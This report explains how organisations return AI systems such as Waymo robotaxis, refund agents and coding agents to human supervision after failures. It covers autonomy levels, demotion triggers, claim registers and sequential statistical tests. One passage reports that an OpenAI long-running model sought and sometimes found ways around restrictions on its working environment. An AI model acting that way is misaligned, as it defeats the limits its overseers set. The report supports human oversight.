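# Returning AI systems to human supervision after failures, and correcting earlier claims about them

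## Autonomy levels, supervised operation and claims of validation

When an AI system that an organisation trusted to act alone fails in use, the organisation has to put people back in charge of some or all of the system's work and publicly correct any claims about its reliability that no longer hold. In May 2026 a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, took Elliot Slade and his fiancée down a construction lane of a California freeway at what he estimated was 70 mph. CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* quotes him on riding with nobody at the wheel: "You can't jump into the seat. No one was picking up." Waymo had opened freeways to riders only the previous November. Organisations usually rely on tests when they decide to let a system do more without a person, and they often publish the results.

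An autonomy level is how much a system may do without a person's approval. The organisation sets it, sometimes under a regulator's permit, and it is distinct from what the system is able to do. The level applies within an operating domain, the conditions in which the system may work, such as road types and weather for a car or kinds of task or customer for software. In supervised operation, a person either approves each action or watches and can step in before harm occurs. Demotion means lowering the level after someone has raised it, for all or part of the system's work, and restoration means raising it again. A trigger is an event or measured value that starts a demotion, or a review of whether to demote. A validation claim is a public statement that somebody tested the system and found that it reached a stated standard.

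### Five levels, named by the user's role

Researchers use the word "autonomy" for both a property of an AI agent and a decision about its design. (An agent, here, is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment.) *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers measure such systems, treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

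Their scale therefore does not measure skill. To illustrate this, they keep the computer-using model, tools, machine and request the same at every level and change only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search terms or completes code, and carries out nothing unless the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.
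2. Collaborator. Both plan and both work, often in parallel. The user can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and executes over long stretches and asks the user for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way of taking over.
4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it cannot get further alone, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential.
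5. Observer. The agent makes every decision. The user can read the activity log and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

The list also serves as an inventory of controls, which matters for demotion. A company running an agent at level 5 can stop it at once, but can't supervise it until someone builds in a point at which a person can approve or amend what it does.

Feng and colleagues also propose an "autonomy certificate". A third party, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit, would test an agent and certify the highest autonomy level at which it may run, given its technical components and environment. If the developer changed the components or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would expire and the developer would have to renew it. The expiry rule is useful because it ties permission to the conditions of the test, so permission can end before anything has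 gone wrong.

They also see a limit to using autonomy levels to judge risk. A level-5 agent that can earn money by itself poses about the same risk as a level-4 agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to do so, even though the level-5 agent may look more dangerous.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, take the separation further by rating capability and allowed autonomy on separate scales. They work at ExxonMobil and wrote the framework for its internal reviews. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5. At A1 a person does the work and calls the agent for small, bounded tasks. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved,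 be reversible, or have some other limit on the damage they can do. At A4 people set goals and constraints but no longer approve steps, and at A5 they set policy and leave the rest to the agent.

A system's capability level limits how much autonomy it can have, so a C4 system can run at A4 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, and they choose a lower level if it isn't. A system whose risk is unacceptable even at A1 goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who can do a task alone but still needs a signature before doing it.

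The paper describes two systems that ExxonMobil runs with less autonomy than their capability ratings allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is rated C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt the data systems downstream. According to the paper, the company could move it back to A2 if conditions changed, without reassessing its capability. The other system helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only advises (A2), because nobody can correct a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well.

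A system can be demoted quickly because nobody has to establish what it can do, or why it failed, before narrowing what it may do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) worked this way on November 11, 2026, when it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction required no change to the cars.

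Some evidence suggests that the gap between ability and permission is common. Anthropic studied sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the longest stretches of unattended work had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across Claude model releases, but it would probably have jumped when new models came out if new capability were the only cause. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

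The separation has two weak points. First, a permission limits a system only as far as it is enforced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that kept looking for ways around the restrictions on its working environment and sometimes found them, whereas earlier models had stopped. With a system like that, writing a lower level into a policy document achieves little. Second, a failure is itself evidence about capability. Lowering the permission first is sensible, but the organisation still needs to reassess capability afterwards, and a framework that makes the reassessment optional makes it easy to skip. The two ExxonMobil cases don't establish how well the approach works, because Zheng and colleagues don't compare either system with the same system at a higher level.

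### Demotion and its neighbours

A demotion restricts what a system is permitted to do but keeps it in operation. In November 2026 Waymo stopped selling driverless freeway rides in every market. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its cars also kept driving themselves on city streets. News reports called this a pause, and Waymo used the same word in May. This report counts it as a demotion because it restricted only part of the operating domain.

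OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after the failures just described, and later restored limited access with new monitoring.

Fixing a system's software does not by itself change what the system is permitted to do. Waymo updated its cars' handling of construction zones in the early summer of 2026. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the company let riders back onto Phoenix freeways on July 29, which was a further decision.

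A recall is a legal category that can cover a software update, so the cars don't necessarily go back to a garage. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, interviewed in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), explained that Waymo has to designate such software updates as recalls with the government. A 2026 filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,871 Waymo driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* notes that the recall that followed in November was handled with a software update and the taxis stayed in service. A recall can therefore happen with or without a demotion.

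Permanent withdrawal ends the permission with no plan to restore it. The closest case among driverless cars is Cruise. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise no longer holds the state's permits for commercial service or for driverless testing.

### Approving actions and interrupting them

Supervised operation covers two arrangements that require different things of the people involved. One is approval, in which nothing happens until a person agrees. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported in March 2026 that, after a run of outages, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes this, and told Fortune (2026) that no such sign-off is required and that only one of the incidents involved AI. The case is therefore more useful as an example of how approval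 works than as evidence that an AI system's autonomy was reduced.

Under monitoring, the system acts while a person watches and can interrupt it. The safety driver in a test car is the standard example. The California DMV requires companies to report every "disengagement", in which the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or some other concern.

Users of coding agents seem to shift from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. According to Anthropic figures reported by Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, which rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increase, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of oversight strategy. The figures fit that interpretation, but experienced users could also be interrupting more because they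 hand over harder work, and the figures don't measure how many bad actions got through.

Monitoring counts as supervision only if the person can act in time. Waymo's remote staff advise cars that request help, but Hawkins told KJZZ that the connection delay becomes a big issue at freeway speed. At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 metres every second, so a person who sees a problem on a screen two seconds late is too late to intervene. Software agents can leave more time for intervention. OpenAI's new monitor reviews a session as a whole, can pause it, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

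### The claim behind the permission

Returning a system to supervision and correcting earlier claims about it belong together because the organisation granted the autonomy based on a validation claim. A failure serious enough to justify demotion often also reveals a problem with that claim. The claim may have been false from the start, for example because the testers miscounted. It may be out of date because the system or its surroundings changed after the test. Or it may be too broad, covering conditions that nobody tested. OpenAI's case shows how a claim can be too broad. Its existing evaluations had not captured the failures that turned up in internal use, and it warns that tests meant for models doing shorter work may miss what a long-running model does. A statement that the model had passed those tests would have been accurate, but little evidence of how the model would behave during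 a week of unattended work.

An organisation that reduces the system's autonomy also needs to correct its earlier claim about the system. Otherwise, customers, regulators and other firms that copied its reasoning will go on relying on a standard that the system no longer meets.

Some claims, however, remain true after a failure. In May, Waymo said that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day" (SFist, 2026). At 10,000 passages a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean a failure every ten days, or about 36 a year, and the statement would still be true. It would be true at almost any failure rate because it counts only successes, which makes it a weak basis for granting autonomy.

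A safety claim can also remain valid after a failure if it measures something the failure didn't affect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but cautioned that differences in reporting make the comparison difficult. A car that drives into a closed work zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count, and Waymo says the November construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. The crash figure can therefore remain valid even if the DMV is right to take the cars off the freeway.

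In a hypothetical example, a retailer lets an AI agent decide 4,000 refund requests a day without human approval. The agent's maker advertises it as "validated at 99% accuracy", based on a test of 1,000 past cases in which it got 10 wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the 1% error rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the test result would be surprising if the true rate were outside that range. The retailer audits 100 decisions a day after the agent has made them. This is not supervised operation, because the audits measure errors but don't prevent them.

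If the agent makes the right decision 99% of the time, as claimed, it still makes 40 wrong decisions every day. A customer whose refund is wrongly refused has a fair complaint, but that one error is not evidence that the 99% figure is wrong.

Then the retailer changes its refund policy, and the agent's true error rate rises to 3%. Wrong decisions go from 40 a day to 120. The software hasn't changed, and its maker described the test on 1,000 cases accurately, but all of those cases came from the old policy. The confidence interval doesn't protect against this, because it accounts for chance in which 1,000 cases were picked, not for a change in the kind of case that arrives. Under the certificate scheme of Feng and colleagues, the policy change alone could have voided the permission before the first wrong refund. Without such a rule, the retailer has only its audit. The average number of errors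 the audit finds rises from one a day to three, but on roughly one day in five the auditors will still find no more than one.

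## Setting the rules for demotion before deployment

The retailer with the refund agent audits 100 decisions a day, but nobody has decided what to do after a bad result. When the daily count of errors rises from one to three, an auditor mentions it to a manager. The manager asks the agent's maker, who replies, correctly, that three errors in 100 could be bad luck. Meanwhile, the agent keeps deciding 4,000 requests a day. The retailer could have made these decisions before launch, when no customer was waiting for money.

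### What has to exist on the first day

An agent rarely needs the same autonomy level for every task. The retailer could split its daily requests into ordinary returns, gift-card refunds and refunds above $200, and give each kind its own level. If the agent starts to mishandle gift-card refunds, the retailer can return those to human supervision without changing the levels for the other requests.

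Each kind of task needs written triggers. A usable trigger specifies what to measure, over how many decisions, and which level the agent drops to when the number crosses the limit. It also specifies whether crossing the limit demotes the agent at once or only opens a review. (The right value for the limit depends on how much harm an error does, and is a separate problem.)

A list of triggers covers only the failures its writers thought of, so a named person also needs the authority to demote the agent when no trigger has fired. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Neither should have to find the cause of a problem before demoting the agent, or get approval from a manager whose targets depend on how many requests the agent handles.

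California's rules for driverless cars, adopted in April 2026, give officials this kind of authority. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "imminent hazard" as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if nobody restricts or stops operations before the investigation ends. Officials can therefore act on a danger they don't yet understand. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, the company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must provide one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. A retailer could likewise demote a system first and settle any dispute afterwards.

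The same rules give police and fire officials a narrower power than the department's. They can declare an area off limits during an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

The authority is of little use if the switch to human approval doesn't work, so the retailer has to build the approval step in advance and rehearse using it. It could move gift-card refunds to human approval on a quiet morning and check that every request lands in a reviewer's queue and that no money leaves without a signature. Similarly, California requires car companies to describe in their safety documents how they test their incident response plans, and the state's DMV gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples.

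Returning to human approval also requires enough reviewers. If a reviewer needs three minutes per request, 4,000 requests a day take 200 hours, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. A retailer that bought the agent to avoid employing those 25 people probably doesn't have them, so following its written plan to "return to human approval" would in practice stop refunds. This is another reason to set levels by kind of task. If gift cards make up 2% of requests, one person can review all of them in four hours a day.

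### A register of claims

The retailer also needs a list of what it and its supplier have told people about the agent. A claim register links each public claim to its evidence, its scope and the autonomy it was used to justify. An entry for the refund agent might look like this, with the details invented to fit the example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Validated at 99% accuracy" |
| Where it appears | The maker's advertising; the retailer's returns page; a letter to the retailer's payment provider |
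| Evidence | Test on 1,000 past requests, 10 decided wrongly; 95% confidence interval for the error rate 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Scope | Requests under the refund policy in force when the maker ran the test |
| Autonomy it justified | Deciding 4,000 requests a day without approval |
| Lapses when | The refund policy changes, the maker changes the model, or the retailer adds a new kind of refund |
| Continuing check | Audit of 100 decisions a day |
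| Owner | Head of customer operations |
| Status | Current |

The "lapses when" row works like the expiry rule in Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate. The owner would have marked the claim as lapsed on the day the refund policy changed, and the entry would have shown which autonomy the claim no longer supported. The row listing where the claim appears saves time later, because each place listed may need a correction.

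Khan and Kumar K S (2026), who work at Intel, describe something close to this on a much smaller scale in *Soei*. They built a prototype that records what AI coding agents do. It treats an agent's report that a task is finished as a claim, and upgrades the claim to "verified" only if an independent check ran after the last edit. In the full design, any later edit sends the task back to "claimed". They tried the prototype on 45 sessions of real work from one developer's computer. Of 322 to-do items that the agent had edited code for and then marked complete, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark. One developer's sessions can't establish a general rate, but they show that completion marks and checks are worth recording separately.

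Khan and Kumar K S also argue that nobody can add such a record afterwards, because evidence that was not captured at the time is lost. The same applies to public claims. A company that starts its register after a failure has to work out from old slides and emails which test a sentence on its website referred to.

In California, a car company has a legal reason to keep track of what it has told regulators. The California DMV can suspend or restrict its deployment permit immediately if the company has misrepresented any information about the safety of its driving system. The DMV can also do so, with the usual 30 days' notice, if an application or other submission contained incorrect or misleading information.

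### A person to promote, a rule to demote

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives formulas for the conditions under which an agent moves between autonomy levels. The agent learns to work the way a particular professional does, and each of its skills is in one of four states.

- Pre-L0, observe only. The agent watches people work and produces nothing.
- L0, sandbox. It writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every one.
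- L1, draft. It produces outputs meant for use, but a person approves each before it has any outside effect.
- L2, autonomous. It acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

To leave the observation state, a skill needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The organisation calculates it over a window of consecutive outputs:

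correction rate = outputs corrected in the window ÷ outputs in the window

If reviewers corrected 5 of the last 500 refund decisions, the rate is 1%. A skill moves up one state when it meets three conditions and a person authorises the move on the record:

1. The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The rate is at or below a fixed limit.
3. A set share of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable quality score. This condition applies only if the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality.

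An agent that needed no corrections in any window could never satisfy the first condition, because no rate is lower than zero. An agent with a steady true rate of 1% would satisfy it a little under half the time, by chance. Weber and Taneja don't discuss this problem. The condition suits a skill that starts badly and improves, but one that is good from the start needs another route to promotion. The condition is also a weak test after a demotion, when the comparison may be with the window that led to the demotion and almost any recovery counts as an improvement. Promotion then depends mostly on the fixed limit.

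The system demotes a skill automatically, without anyone's authorisation, when the skill's correction rate rises above a second limit or when its out-of-distribution uncertainty, a measure of how unfamiliar its inputs are, exceeds a separate limit. To be promoted again, the skill has to meet the promotion conditions again and a person has to sign off again.

The rules for demotion and promotion differ mostly because a wrong promotion does more harm. If the retailer demotes the refund agent needlessly, it pays for reviewers it didn't need. If it promotes the agent wrongly, customers lose money before anyone checks the agent's work. The evidence for promotion is also weaker, because a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is good or that its reviewers have stopped reading carefully. A high rate is less likely to have a harmless explanation, and if it does (a reviewer has become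 too strict, for example), somebody can sort it out while the agent is under supervision. A rule can also demote the agent at any hour, without waiting for someone to make the decision. Promotion requires a signature, which records who accepted the risk in case the organisation later has to explain why the agent was working alone.

At L2, the agent acts alone and nobody reviews most of its outputs. A wrong decision that nobody sees doesn't raise the correction rate, so the demotion rule depends on someone continuing to check a sample. The refund agent makes 20,000 decisions in the five days it takes to collect 500 audited ones. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks with planted errors to see whether reviewers are still paying attention, but their formulas don't set a minimum amount of checking at L2.

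Weber and Taneja's pilot measured whether the system could recover the quality of its output after a change of topic. It didn't test the demotion rule, since no skill changed state. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per arm, with one AI model writing the answers and another scoring them on six qualities, such as whether the answer gave a realistic next step. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930. The system then switched to a method that generates several answers and can combine them, and the average returned to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals, so the drop and the recovery could both be noise, and they say the pilot illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish a general result. Both work for Pheo, the firm that proposes the design. The demotion rule is a sensible proposal, but its limits haven't been specified and there is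 no record of its use.

### Circuit breakers and evidence gates

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. Malik works on Azure networking at Microsoft. The agents have five trust levels, from advisory, where the agent suggests a repair and an engineer carries it out, to self-improving, where the agent can revise its own procedures.

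Demotion works through "circuit breakers". If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a limit within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can fall back to advisory. The system also tracks how often engineers override the agents, and a pattern of overrides triggers a review that may lead to demotion.

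The breaker for a single category catches failures that the overall error rate would hide. Suppose the refund agent gets 30% of gift-card refunds wrong and 1% of everything else. If gift cards make up 2% of requests, the overall error rate is only about 1.6%, even though 24 gift-card customers a day get a wrong answer. But small categories produce little evidence. A random audit of 100 decisions includes about two gift-card refunds. If the auditors set aside 20 of their 100 daily checks for gift cards, they would find about six errors a day, and the problem would be obvious within the week.

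The global breaker becomes more disruptive to use as the agents succeed. Malik reports that they cut repair times from hours to minutes and greatly reduced the number of incidents engineers had to deal with. Falling back to advisory mode would return all of that work to the engineers at once, probably when the network is already having problems. A provider that wants to rely on this breaker has to keep enough engineers in practice.

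Malik's system is in production, unlike the one Weber and Taneja propose. He reports that it resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person and takes unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases. But he doesn't say what the limits are, how often a breaker tripped, or what happened to a category after a demotion. The published evaluation doesn't show whether the breakers work well, because it measures the agents only while they are trusted. He also describes promotion as automatic once performance has stayed above the limits for a minimum period, whereas Weber and Taneja require a signature.

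Khan and Kumar K S propose gates in place of breakers. A coding agent would earn each level of autonomy, for one class of task, by producing a specified kind of evidence. To hand back edited code without approval at every step, it would have to show that each claim of completion was either verified or openly flagged as unverified. To run several sessions that build on one another, it would need at least 95% of its completion claims to be verified. The agent they studied reached 42.2% across 45 sessions.

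An agent would lose a level automatically when one of these measures got worse, either in real work or when engineers re-ran old tasks. The re-runs are a useful addition to the breakers, which act only after real failures. If a new version of the underlying model checks less of its work, a re-run could reveal this and trigger a demotion before a customer encounters the problem.

All of this is still a proposal. The prototype only observes, and the component that would enforce the gates doesn't exist. The prototype can detect that a check ran but not whether the code passed, and any gate would need that result.

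### A ladder in law

California relies on officials rather than formulas. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department's April 28 announcement, sets out three steps. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to carry the public commercially. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy vehicles must complete 500,000. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, puts the total for a light vehicle at 100,000 miles or more before driverless commercial service.

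Those distances are too short to measure rare failures well. A company that drove 50,000 miles without a serious failure could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. A busy fleet could cover that distance in a day. Assessing safety therefore depends mostly on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case has to cover the hardware, the software and the company's operations.

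A company that already has a deployment permit must go through a shorter version of this process to expand the permit. To add a type of road or a new area, or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, the company needs an updated safety case, another 25,000 test miles for an ordinary light vehicle, and the California DMV's approval.

The California DMV can impose partial restrictions in cases that don't call for full suspension. It can reduce the number of cars, their hours, or their operating domain, which includes the area, the types of road and the weather. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car. The regulation's list is open-ended, and the department's announcement adds speed restrictions.

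A regulator that can only suspend a driverless car permit or leave it alone has no good response to a fault that shows up in one setting. Suspension takes every car off the road, including those on routes where nothing has gone wrong, so officials have reason to wait until they are very sure. A narrower restriction that addresses the fault harms the company and its passengers less, so officials can justify it sooner and on less evidence. The cars also keep producing evidence in the conditions that remain open. A regulator that can impose restrictions can also return the system to supervised operation by ordering a test driver back into the car.

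A partial restriction is inadequate if the fault also affects what the system is still allowed to do. A self-driving car that misreads the cones around a freeway work zone may also misread cones on a city street, where it drives more slowly but near more pedestrians. Officials who restrict only freeway driving are judging that the cause is specific to freeways, sometimes before anyone knows what it is.

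California's rules set numerical criteria for promotions but not for demotions. To demote a system, an official has to find an imminent hazard or an unreasonable risk, and Inside Global Tech points out that the regulations never define "unreasonable risk". This lets officials judge events nobody foresaw, but it makes demotions hard to predict. The department used this power in November 2026, when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving.

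### The objection from needless switching

Automatic demotion could make a system bounce between levels. It might be demoted after a few unlucky errors and promoted again after a few days without any, so staff would spend their time reorganising their work even though the system hadn't changed.

A badly designed rule would move an agent in and out of supervision by chance. Suppose a retailer uses windows of 500 checked decisions and a single error limit of 1% for both demoting an agent and restoring its autonomy. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 1% will exceed the limit in about 38% of windows and meet it in the rest. Demoting the agent after any single error would be far worse, since almost every window contains at least one.

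Weber and Taneja reply that they use a rate so that ordinary noise doesn't move a skill up and down. As the example shows, a rate isn't enough if the limit is close to normal performance. Setting different limits for demotion and restoration helps, just as a thermostat uses two temperatures to avoid constantly switching the heating on and off. If the retailer demotes above 2% and restores only at 1% or below, the same agent gets demoted by chance in about one window in 75. An agent whose true rate has risen to 3% still gets caught in about 88% of windows. Weber and Taneja's formulas have separate limits but don't require a gap between them, so an organisation could set both at the same value and lose the benefit.

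The signature may matter more than either. Once the refund agent is back under approval, reviewers see all 4,000 decisions a day, so a window of 500 fills in an eighth of a day. Comparing a window with the one three windows earlier takes four windows, or half a day. An agent could meet every numerical condition on the afternoon of its demotion and, if promotion were automatic, be working alone again by evening. The system can demote an agent automatically, but a person has to agree before the agent is promoted again.

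The remaining objection is that false alarms do harm. For the retailer, a false alarm means paying reviewers and issuing refunds more slowly, which is tolerable if it is rare. If it happens every month, somebody will probably raise the limit or switch the trigger off. False alarms do more harm in Malik's network, because demoting the system to an advisory role unnecessarily makes repairs take hours instead of minutes, and customers may be offline while they wait. The automatic rule is easier to defend there if it applies to one category of incident at a time and an engineer on duty decides whether to demote the whole system.

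## Deciding when a failure calls for demotion

After a bad result, the retailer can lower the refund agent's autonomy level at once or leave the agent running while somebody investigates. The choice depends on how likely it is that something is really wrong and how much harm the agent could do in the meantime. Demotion requires 200 hours of human approval a day, which costs $5,000 at $25 an hour. If the suspected fault would do $500,000 of harm a day, demotion is worth its cost when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1%. If the fault would do $8,000 of harm a day, the chance has to exceed about 63%, so a short investigation first is reasonable.

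### What each trigger shows

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| One severe event | Demote at once |
| Error rate above a limit set in advance | Demote at once |
| Work outside the tested domain | Demote at once, for that work only |
| The same failure again after a fix | Demote at once |
| A regulator's order | Demote at once, as far as the order requires |
| A rise in human overrides | Review |
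| A flaw in the original test | Review with a deadline, and demote if nothing else supports the level |

A single severe event can be strong evidence against a claim that such events are very rare. Suppose the agent's maker said that the agent would send one customer's bank details to another at most once in 10 million decisions, but it does so within its first 100,000 decisions, which take 25 days. If the claim were true, the chance of this happening so early would be about 1%. The claim is probably wrong, and the next event could do as much harm as this one.

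Once an agent works alone, its error rate has to be estimated from a sample of its work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that software has cleared on its own, because hospitals report too few adverse events to rely on those reports alone. This estimate can mislead. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Staff treat the patient, the pressure never falls, and the correct warning looks like an error. The better such a system works, the faster its performance appears to decline. An automatic limit on the error rate is safe for refunds because an auditor can check each decision against the written policy, whatever happened afterwards.

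Nobody knows how well a system does work outside the domain it was tested in. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* cites a widely used sepsis algorithm that produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care. Waiting for errors to accumulate is a poor way to notice such a change. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods of detecting data drift, partly on X-rays from the arrival of COVID-19, and found that performance alone is not a good proxy for changes in the inputs. The retailer should therefore also monitor the kinds of requests it receives. If customers start asking for refunds on a product line that the test never covered, those requests should go to people immediately, because the agent's permission never properly covered them.

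When a failure recurs after a fix, as Waymo's construction-zone failures did, the organisation either misunderstood the cause or fixed only part of it, and the tests it used to approve the fix don't detect the fault. It has little basis for trusting a second fix of the same kind, so the system should work under supervision while engineers investigate the cause again.

When a regulator orders a restriction, the organisation must first comply, even though the order may rest on evidence it doesn't have. Feng, Phillips and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to suspend an algorithm's licence if its performance drifts substantially at several sites, a pattern no single hospital could see. The organisation still has to check whether the fault extends beyond what the order restricts.

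A rise in human overrides is harder to interpret because, as Weber and Taneja point out, it can have three causes: the experts have changed how they work, the agent has got worse, or the standard for judging its output has changed. Only a decline in the agent calls for demotion. Their design nevertheless demotes the agent automatically when corrections pass a limit. This is defensible if the corrections come from auditors judging a random sample against a fixed standard. It is less defensible if they come from overrides in everyday work, because a new, stricter supervisor could cause a good agent to be demoted.

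A low override rate doesn't prove that an AI system is working well. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked eight readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject the findings of commercial chest X-ray software over ten sessions. Agreement with the software didn't rise at one trust. At the other, their statistical model implies that it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Because the researchers didn't know which findings were correct, they couldn't tell whether those readers had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it.

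Finding a flaw in the original test removes a reason to trust the system but doesn't show that the system is bad. If the refund agent's 1,000 test cases were in its training data, the retailer may still have six months of clean audits. A review can check whether those audits alone support the agent's current level of autonomy. If they don't, the retailer should withdraw the permission. The review needs a deadline of days, because the agent keeps its autonomy until the review is finished.

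### A fixed daily limit

The simplest demotion rule based on an error rate is to count errors in a fixed number of cases. The retailer could demote the agent on any day when its audit of 100 decisions finds 4 or more errors. At the claimed error rate of 1%, this rule would demote the agent by chance on about 1.8% of days. If the true rate rises to 3%, the audit would find 4 or more errors on only about 35% of days. Demotion would therefore take nearly three days on average, and the agent would make 80 extra wrong decisions on each of those days.

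Moving the limit helps with one problem and worsens the other:

| Demote at | False alarm at a 1% error rate | Chance per day of catching 3% | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors | One day in 13 | 58% | 1.7 days |
| 4 or more errors | One day in 54 | 35% | 2.8 days |
| 5 or more errors | One day in 291 | 18% | 5.5 days |

A larger audit would improve both, but it costs more. The rule also discards some evidence, because the count restarts every morning. An agent that made three errors every day would never reach the limit of four, even though three errors a day for a week is strong evidence against a 1% error rate.

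### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for factory quality control that updates the evidence after every case and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. Users choose two error rates to compare and the risk of a wrong decision they will accept at each. The retailer compares 1% with 3%, accepting a 5% risk of demoting an agent whose true rate is 1% and a 10% risk of clearing one whose true rate is 3%.

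Each audited decision then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that result is at 3% than at 1%:

- an error adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01) = 1.099
- a correct decision subtracts 0.0204, because ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = −0.0204
- the retailer demotes the agent when the total reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89
- it clears the agent when the total falls to ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25

A total of 2.89 means that the results so far are 18 times as probable at a 3% error rate as at 1%. Three errors in the first 22 cases are enough to reach that total, because the errors add 3.296 and the 19 correct decisions subtract 0.388, which leaves 2.91. Clearing the agent takes longer. Even if it makes no errors, the auditors need 111 correct decisions, which is more than a day's audit. If the true error rate is 1% or 3%, the test takes about two days on average to reach a decision.

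### A running total that can't fall below zero

Wald's test is designed for something that doesn't change, such as the quality of a batch of parts, but the refund agent may be good today and bad next month. If the retailer let the total keep running, a period of good performance would make a later decline slower to detect. At a 1% error rate the total falls by about 0.92 a day, so after 30 days it would be near −28. If the error rate then rose to 3%, the total would climb by about 1.3 a day and take more than three weeks to reach 2.89.

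The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes the credit by resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score of the latest case)

The agent's good record from last month no longer delays an alarm. But the test now never clears the agent and stops, so a false alarm will happen eventually, and the 5% risk from Wald's test no longer applies. The retailer has to consider the average time between false alarms instead, which is only about 24 days with the limit still at 2.89. Raising the limit to 3.65 increases it to about 55 days, roughly the same as with the daily limit of 4 errors.

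At that setting, the chart catches a rise to 3% after 2.3 days on average, compared with 2.8 days for the daily limit. This prevents about 40 wrong decisions, a modest gain from the same audits. The daily limit never catches the agent that makes exactly three errors every day, but the chart catches it on the third day if the errors are evenly spaced.

The chart works less well if the real change is smaller than the one the retailer set it to detect. With these scores, the total tends to rise only when the error rate exceeds about 1.8%. A rise to 1.5% adds 20 wrong decisions a day, and the chart takes about 13 days on average to signal it. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when AI agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, cites earlier work showing that when the assumed change is wrong, the delay can exceed the time between false alarms.

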